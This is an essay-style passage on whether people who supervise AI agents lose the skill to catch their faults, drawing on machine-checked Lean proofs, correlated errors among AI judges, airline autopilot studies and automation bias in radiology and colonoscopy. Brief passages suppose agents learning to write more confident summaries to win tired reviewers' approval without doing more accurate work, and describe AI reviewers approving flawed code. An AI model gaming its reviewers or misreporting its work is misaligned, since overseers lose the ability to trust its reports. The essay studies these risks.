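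Another objection is that the measured effects are small or temporary. Mitchell and colleagues answer with a growing number of personal accounts and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This reply is weak because personal accounts can't show the size of a loss, and the brain activity of essay writers is a poor guide to whether a programmer will catch a fault. Someone who is slow on the first day without a tool may also recover within a week. Pilots are a better test because they have worked with automation for decades.

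Better interfaces could help, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. In the experiment, participants readily noticed faulty code when a failed check pointed to it. But somebody has to think of the right check, and the refund code passed all its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that no screen design prevents the fatigue of a long session. Bainbridge worried that users may learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything easy to understand, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

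### What each view predicts

The most direct test would follow trained people for a year or more and measure how many faults they catch with the AI running, since a fall in unaided performance alone wouldn't show that oversight skill had eroded. Pessimists expect people who only supervise to fall behind colleagues who still do some of the work by hand. Those who think making more decisions improves judgment should expect the supervisors to get better.

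If supervisors get worse from lack of practice, those who oversee very reliable systems should decline most, because they rarely have to diagnose anything. A few days' rest shouldn't restore their skill, but it should help if the cause is fatigue. If the cause is automation bias, supervisors should do better as soon as something makes them suspicious. Bainbridge's point about generations also implies that newcomers who have only supervised will stay behind the veterans. If people can learn to review by reviewing, that gap should close as newcomers gain experience and feedback.

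If the feedback loop exists, agents trained on the approvals of tired reviewers should write more confident summaries without doing more accurate work.

People who think the old skill no longer matters could accept all these results. To prove them wrong, the pessimists would need to show that more serious faults get through where reviewers have lost skill, even after other machines have checked the work. Such evidence could take years to emerge. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research center on combining human and machine intelligence, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight." A company that wants to see it sooner has to measure now how well its reviewers catch faults, while most of them still remember doing the work.

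## The case that the old skill need not be kept

Most programmers have lost the skill of writing machine code, the instructions a processor runs, and hardly anyone misses it. Early programmers wrote machine code by hand, but programs called compilers now produce it from ordinary code. Few programmers read the result, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them worse supervisors.

Calculators had a similar effect on arithmetic. The World Economic Forum's essay treats the decline of mental arithmetic as a warning, but supporters of the third position can find it reassuring. An accountant who has forgotten long division can still see that a total is ten times too large and compare it with the bank statement. This requires some feeling for numbers, but that is a much smaller skill than the one the calculator replaced.

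On this view, people should stop reading agents' code line by line and learn to specify, test and audit it instead. The shop's engineer would write down a rule, such as "no return may lead to more than one refund". Machines would test how the code handles payment companies that answer late, twice or never. Every evening, another program would compare the refunds paid with the goods returned, which would expose a double refund even if nobody had read the code. An engineer who could no longer write the refund system could still write the rule and run these checks. Giving up line-by-line reading would also lose little protection, because reading 2,000 lines in twenty minutes is a weak safeguard.

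### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the best case for this position, because a machine can check a proof completely. People or AI models write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2k and 2m, and their sum, 2k + 2m, equals 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number. The kernel would accept this proof and reject a version with a wrong sign. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. This helps because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026)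 calls a "trust bottleneck".

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 mathematics problems. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have caught such an error. But the three withdrawals count as only one case, since they share the same error.

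In a more striking example, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions that blow up in finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible" but see little doubt that the result is correct, because a Lean proof came with it. So mathematicians accept a famous result without being able to follow the argument. Avigad and colleagues regret this because they want proofs that people can learn from and build on. That is a real loss to mathematics, but mathematicians could still use Lean to check the result.

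Lean is also getting easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3) but don't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it could pass. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because a machine can prove it.

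In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, although the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than that, but a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

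Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the machine proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

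Even so, 5,600 lines are only about 2% of the library code that the statement's file depends on. Reading them requires a mathematician who knows what these groups are, but that takes less expertise than proving the theorem.

The checker can also fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A second, separately written checker didn't have this bug, but the developers warn in their release note (Lean, 2026) that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in the other checker.

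Defenders can reply that the kernel is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently, as de Moura explains in *Lean* (2026). A repair to the kernel also protects every later proof. But somebody had to understand the kernel well enough to repair it, just as a few engineers still read machine code to keep compilers working. The sensible version of the third position is therefore that a few specialists should keep the old skill and everyone else can drop it.

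### When the expert is wrong

Keeping an expert in charge can even make the results worse. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. The researchers at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions.

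Such errors are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found mistakes in 30 of the 50 questions in a test that experts had written for AI models. After the researchers repaired or removed the faulty questions, one model's average score rose from 61% to 87%. A reviewer who trusted the original answers would have rejected a lot of correct work.

But the experts could recognize their mistakes because they knew how to do the calculations. People who had lost that skill would have had to trust one side or ask another machine. These problems also had definite answers. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to choose problems worth solving, because agents tend to propose ones that people find dull and are bad at switching to an easier problem when the first proves too hard. They say this is an impression from experience that they can't quantify.

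### Is judgment itself becoming cheap?

Lovén goes further, claiming that competent-looking judgment is almost free, even in work that economists expected people to keep, such as ranking job applicants, reviewing scientific papers and certifying compliance reports. People can no longer safely assume that a review that looks competent came from someone competent.

Lovén expects verified claims to stay scarce, along with reliable records of which models, data and people produced them. Legitimacy (the authority to have a decision accepted) and a community's tolerance for delegating its thinking would also be scarce. Scientists might stop accepting rejections from a journal run entirely by AI reviewers, even if it chose papers as well as before.

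This is an opinion piece without measurements, and it supports the third position less than it seems to. If convincing verdicts take almost no effort to produce but verified ones are scarce, someone or something still has to verify them. A Lean proof can verify a theorem, but checking the refund code may still take an engineer.

Hill (2026) is more cautious in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*. Jev is a model that the company TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026 to make quick, cheap decisions inside other software. Hill argues that judgment wouldn't become abundant even if such machine evaluation became cheap enough to use everywhere. A machine can check whether an investment meets a required rate of return, but somebody has to decide whether that is the right requirement.

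Hill expects good criteria and good evidence to stay scarce. If an agent's summary leaves out that the refund code issues a double refund when the payment company is slow, a hundred evaluators who read only the summary will miss the error. Hill also expects independent opinions, people's attention, and the authority and practical ability to intervene to be in short supply.

Automated evaluation could even create more work for people. Suppose a company has 10,000 transactions a month, and its staff check 1,000 of them. If a machine checks them all and refers 2% to the staff, they have 200 to review, but if it refers 15%, they have 1,500. Hill treats all this as a research question, and doesn't assume that people are better judges or that machines could never set some of the criteria.

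### Where the compiler comparison breaks down

A compiler works from a precise definition of its programming language, which settles what a program must do. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used tools like Lean to prove some compilers correct. A request to refund customers who return goods has no such definition. The request leaves open whether to refund the delivery fee and what to do if the bank doesn't respond.

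The obvious reply is to write better specifications. A useful specification can be much shorter than the code, though one that settled every detail might be as long and as hard to check. For example, the rule that each return leads to at most one refund takes one sentence, and it covers late answers, crashes and impatient customers. If the engineer doesn't think of the rule, an AI model might suggest it. The engineer still has to recognize a good rule and notice when an important one is missing, which probably takes less skill than writing the code but takes some.

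In practice, reviewers often have no formal specification or full set of tests, only the code and a description in ordinary language, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) points out. Formal proofs can leave gaps as well. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, reports five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic software, parts of which have such proofs. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. The two companies are in open dispute, but both statements could be true, since a proof covers only the parts that somebody chose to verify.

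Compilers also have millions of users, so someone usually runs into a fault and reports it, and one repair helps everybody. The refund code runs in a single shop, so only the shop and its customers can find its faults.

### How often models make the same mistakes

An AI model that checks another model's work may share that model's blind spots, just as the refund agent overlooked slow answers in both its code and its tests.

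*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. Tests that a model wrote after producing faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written without the code caught 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers left out the easiest faults to find. Writing the tests first takes little effort and improves detection, but it still missed three-quarters of these faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes that people still have to check what results the tests expect.

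Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (recounted in Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). The errors of larger and more accurate models overlapped more.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models always fail on the same items. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with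 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. People often disagree about such sentences too, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested recent GPT, Claude and Grok models on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who each got 8% of cases wrong would both be wrong in about six cases out of 1,000. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 49.

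A reviewer who makes different mistakes from an AI checker can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose the checker catches 90 of 100 faults, and a second, equally good model catches only two of the remaining ten because it tends to miss the same faults. A person who catches half of all faults would catch about five of those ten if their mistakes were independent of the machine's. The mistakes may not be independent, since some faults are hard for everybody. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study of software testing in which models' errors clustered tightly while people's varied widely. If that is typical, even a mediocre human reviewer may be worth keeping.

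Defenders can reply that shared blind spots are only partial. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that the same models had written and that contained proven security flaws. When researchers asked them to look for such flaws, the models recognized 70 programs as vulnerable. They knew enough to find most of the problems but hadn't applied that knowledge while writing. An engineer who knows which question to ask can therefore get much more out of an AI checker.

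A checker may also notice a problem and still approve the work. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI reviewers examined code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. They named a specific concern about how the code worked but still approved it in 163 reviews, and raised no concern in 106. A company could tell its AI reviewers to object more readily, but they would then also reject good code more often.

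Adding a different reviewer helped in Song's test, which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, found 56.7%. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. All three pairs missed more than 40% of the errors.

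The better answer to shared blind spots is a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as the Lean kernel or the evening comparison of refunds with returned goods. Where such checks are cheap and quick, a company has much less reason to preserve the skill of writing or reading the code. Radiologists and lawyers are in a harder position, because a missed tumor may not become apparent for months and a missing contract clause may not matter until the parties go to court.

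## What autopilot did to pilots' skills

Airline pilots show what happens to a skill when a machine takes over the work. They have advantages that most people who supervise AI agents lack, because they usually still fly the takeoff and landing by hand and examiners test them every year. If their skills fade anyway, programmers and doctors have reason to worry that theirs will too.

### What each machine took over

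A pilot flying through cloud without automation has to read the instruments, decide how to move the controls, and move them. The pilot also has to keep track of where the aircraft is and what comes next, and notice if an instrument is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the systems that now do these jobs.

The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director shows which control movements would keep the aircraft on course, so a pilot flying by hand can follow its cues. The flight management computer does most of the navigation. Pilots enter the whole route before departure, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next. An alerting system detects failures and often recommends a remedy.

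A pilot who switches off only the autopilot therefore practices the hand movements but little of the thinking. Crews are still supposed to do active monitoring, which means following an automated system step by step and forming their own expectation of what it should do next. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, they should make a rough calculation of their own. This gives pilots some mental practice on every flight, but only if they do it.

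### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Eleven switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two switched off the flight director as well. None still practiced navigating by radio beacon, the method the computer had replaced.

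The pilots flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area without autopilot or flight director, they left the assigned course once in 48 tries, strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times, and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed seven times. With the automation on, the counts were zero, one and four, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, though in the other they missed only two.

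The pilots navigated much worse. They had to use radio beacons and charts to approach an airport most of them had never flown to, with a copilot who carried out orders but gave no advice. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who still can't see the runway must give up the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the task without an error. The pilots who made these mistakes had lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner called keeping track of this "flat-out intellectual work," according to Inside Science.

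The last test comes closest to measuring supervisory skill. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the alerting system's warnings and simulated three failures. The pilot's altimeter lagged, the heading indicator showed the wrong direction, and a blockage in the air-pressure sensors made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Pilots out of 16 who… | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
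|---|---|---|---|
| remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left their altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Across the three failures, the pilots noticed the problem in 47 of 48 cases and diagnosed it in 37, but in 33 cases the aircraft still went off course or came close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots got at most two stall warnings and the rest got four to 13. Pilots who said they practiced such problems in regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

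Casner and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots had become worse, because they tested each pilot once and had neither earlier scores nor a comparison group that had flown with less automation. Their comparison between hand skills and thinking skills is also uneven, because most of the pilots had kept up some hand flying but none had kept up navigation by beacon. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits the study with finding that thinking skills declined by about 30% over four months without practice, and bases a forgetting curve partly on that figure.

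### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was running and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Statistically, wandering accounts for about 30% (0.56 squared) of the variation in errors between pilots. Its correlation with the number of stall warnings was higher, at 0.76.

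Casner and colleagues suggest that the poorer navigators may have fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer handled it. If so, active monitoring could help preserve the skill. But pilots who navigate badly may find the computer's work harder to follow and stop trying, or poor concentration may cause both the mind-wandering and the navigation errors. The researchers found no link between mind-wandering and hand-flying errors, which is slight evidence against general carelessness as the explanation, although the pilots made few such errors. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind-wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

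A better test would randomly assign some pilots to practice active monitoring for a year, and compare their navigation with other pilots' before and after that year. Casner and colleagues also call for more research, but they wonder whether people can get any better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

### What fades when people stop flying

Older experiments did measure skills before and after a break. In the best known, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly a simulator on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees lost more of their skill at procedures than at steering, according to *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention. Those who had trained for ten sessions stayed ahead of those who had trained for five. Gawron also describes a 1972 study of simulated spacecraft control, in which steering skill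 declined only moderately during the first three months, while skill at procedures deteriorated badly within one month.

Some evidence therefore suggests that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills. However, *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review for NASA, attributes the difference largely to how a task is organized, and rejects a division into two kinds of task. In steering, each movement follows from the last, while a procedure may be a list of steps with little to connect them. If this is right, a programmer who understands why a payment system works the way it does should remember more than one who has memorized a checklist for reviewing it.

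Lost skills also come back quickly. Gawron cites an earlier review in which people typically regained their old level in fewer than half as many trials as they had first needed. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots whose flying had slipped needed an average of 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Such retraining helps a pilot returning from a long leave, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm has no time for it, and an engineer with twenty minutes to review a release has very little.

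Knowledge of the automation itself can fade too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who had flown recently with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight away for one to two years. The pilots seemed to retain their knowledge of basic flight controls and engines, but were more likely to forget what the flight management system and the autopilot do and how they interact. Those who had been away longest also seemed to collect and combine information slightly less often.

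The groups were small, and time away didn't explain every problem. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern (a loop that an aircraft flies while it waits), and those who had flown recently did no better. Still, the study suggests that keeping up manual skill isn't enough, because a supervisor also has to remember how the machine works.

### Pilots who land twice a month

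Long-haul pilots work full time but seldom land an aircraft, so they are a closer match for people who supervise a machine every day than pilots who have stopped flying. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. The long-haul pilots, who had made two to four landings in the previous month, flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, who had made about 16. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

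Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found that recent hand flying affected pilots' manual skill but longer-term experience did not. Recent practice affected how well pilots controlled their airspeed, and Ebbatson notes that airspeed control is a factor in many accidents.

In Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits set for pilot licensing tests, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours.

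They were also about 20 years older. The larger study partly solves this problem because it includes long-haul first officers, who are younger than the short-haul captains but have had much less recent practice. It can't separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type, since the long-haul pilots flew a bigger Airbus. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same 126 pilots, but point out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. They also found that long-haul pilots more often tolerated a small, steady error to the left or right instead of continually correcting it, so some of the gap may reflect a different style of flying.

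These results are consistent with the finding that hand skills were mostly intact, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while the studies of long-haul pilots also measured small deviations. A pilot can become less precise long before making a serious mistake. But short-haul pilots use autopilots too, so comparing them with long-haul pilots shows the effect of a lack of practice, not of automation by itself.

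Pilots may not notice their skills declining. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic maneuvers without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots had overrated their skills. Lubold and colleagues also found that what pilots thought they had done differed from what they did.

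Airlines still see signs that pilots' manual flying skills have declined. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the pilots at one large airline made excessive, repeated rudder movements after the autopilot disconnected during an approach. It is unclear whether that airline's pilots used to do better. Halldale also describes a survey in which pilots said they avoided flying by hand because they feared triggering alerts in their airline's flight data monitoring. Monitoring meant to catch unsafe flying can therefore discourage the practice that would make pilots safer in an emergency.

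### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

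Poor flying skill was part of the cause. A crew without reliable airspeed readings can keep the aircraft stable by holding a known nose angle and engine power. But the investigators found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, so the problem was closer to never having learned a skill than to having lost one.

The cockpit's warnings and displays also misled the crew. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The flight director's cues disappeared and reappeared, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up.

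Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues reasonably cite the crash of Flight 447 as a sign of poor manual flying skills, but more hand-flying practice might not have been enough to save the aircraft when a correct action set off the alarm. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so most knew the basic response. The copilots of Flight 447 also had to work out which instruments to believe, at night and in turbulence.

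### Safer flights, rustier pilots

Aviation's safety record is the strongest evidence against the pessimists. Airliners now have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than in the 1960s, and the rate kept falling as automation spread. Even Leonidov, who wants pilots to fly by hand more often, accepts that automation has made flying safer overall. Automation was not the only cause, since engines, air traffic control and training improved too, but the record is still hard to reconcile with the idea that supervisors' loss of skill makes the whole system more dangerous.

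It doesn't show that their skill no longer matters, though. Suppose crews once faced ten emergencies per million flights and handled 90% of them, which left one accident. Automation then cuts the emergencies to one per million flights, but the crews are out of practice and handle only 70%, which leaves 0.3 accidents. Flying is now more than three times as safe. But if the crews had kept their old skill, there would be only 0.1 accidents, so their loss of skill causes two-thirds of the remaining accidents. An airline that looked only at its accident rate would see the improvement and have no reason to suspect that its crews had become less skilled.

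Nobody knows what share of airliner accidents happened because pilots had lost flying skills. In the safety reports reviewed, Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which an airliner went out of control in flight, or about one for every six million flight hours. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor hand flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control movements. This suggests that better pilots could have prevented some of the accidents, but it doesn't show that the pilots had lost a skill, because a pilot may also recognize a problem late due to tiredness or a confusing display.

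The lesson for people who oversee AI agents is that a falling error rate is a good reason to use an agent but little evidence of whether its reviewers could catch the next serious fault. Whether their skill is worth preserving depends on how much harm the remaining faults would do. An airline has good reason to pay for a lot of training to prevent one crash, while a shop that can recover the money from an occasional double refund might reasonably spend less.

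Aviation's record may also be too reassuring, because an autopilot failure is usually obvious. When the autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and a pilot takes over. The refund agent gave no such signal. Casner's pilots noticed nearly every instrument failure, even without the alerting system, and their difficulties mostly came afterwards. But the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues let most of the hidden faults through. People who supervise agents may therefore fail at the first step, noticing that something is wrong.

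## What AI detection tools did to radiologists and endoscopists

Radiologists, who read scans, and endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, have to notice things that are easy to miss. Many now work with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which could harm their work in two ways. A radiologist may miss a tumor because the software failed to mark it, which is called automation bias. Long reliance on the software may also erode the radiologist's skill, making it harder to read scans without it. Switching the software off should stop automation bias but would expose any loss of skill. Most experiments in radiology measure automation bias, while the direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy.

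### When the software is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

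| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, all three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told its beginners from its veterans. When the suggestion was wrong, the veterans did much better than the other two groups, but even they got more than half of those scans wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused, because the radiologists never graded the scans without them, and some of the 12 scans may have been hard to grade.

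Later studies fixed this by showing people the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software falsely flagged an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

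Experience seems to help less when the software misses something. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

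An expert can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and seeing that nothing is there. But when the tool misses something, the expert has no mark to check, just as the engineer had nothing to check when the refund agent's tests passed.

However, the readers didn't simply copy the AI. On the 14 scans where it had wrongly flagged a cancer, the median reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI. If they had deferred to it, they would have cleared fewer. Their response threshold (how much suspicion they need before objecting) may have risen, making them more reluctant to call anyone back, which would explain both results. Or they may have found a mark with a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the AI's marks had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised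 a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the AI. Everyone also read unaided first, so something else may have changed between the two rounds.

AuntMinnie also reports eye-tracking results for the cancers that the AI missed. Readers' eyes settled on a new spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that AI was "closing our eyes." This is too strong, because the difference is about one fewer look every 30 seconds, which seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers.

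Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the AI's, but this may help less than expected. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers altered some of the AI's advice without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the wrong advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they saw it after reading the scan themselves, they still gave up a correct opinion for it in 61 of 180. Adding explanations to the AI's advice lowered both rates.

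The type of mistake the software makes also affects how often people catch it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign lumps. Doctors can also trust the software too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested doctors on Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded the software's correct advice and reached the wrong diagnosis.

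These experiments can't show whether doctors are better off without the software, because they include far more AI mistakes than normal practice does. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 scans that Taib and colleagues used. Suppose that in real screening the AI misses ten of every 100 cancers. If readers' detection of those ten falls from 71% to 39% when they use it, they miss about three more. They still find more cancers overall if the software helps them detect more than three extra among the other 90.

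AI can help when its advice is a more ordinary mix of right and wrong. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read the scans of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without. With AI, they also spent less time on the parts of the breast that the software hadn't marked, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves time when the marks are right, but radiologists could miss a cancer that the software fails to mark.

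Promising experiments don't guarantee a benefit in practice either. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an older generation of detection software, but that studies of hundreds of thousands of women found no sign of the expected benefit.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* that each additional percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient later develops a cancer the examination should have prevented.

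Four Polish centers installed detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on some days and off others, so the doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the installation with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

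Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for differences between the patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

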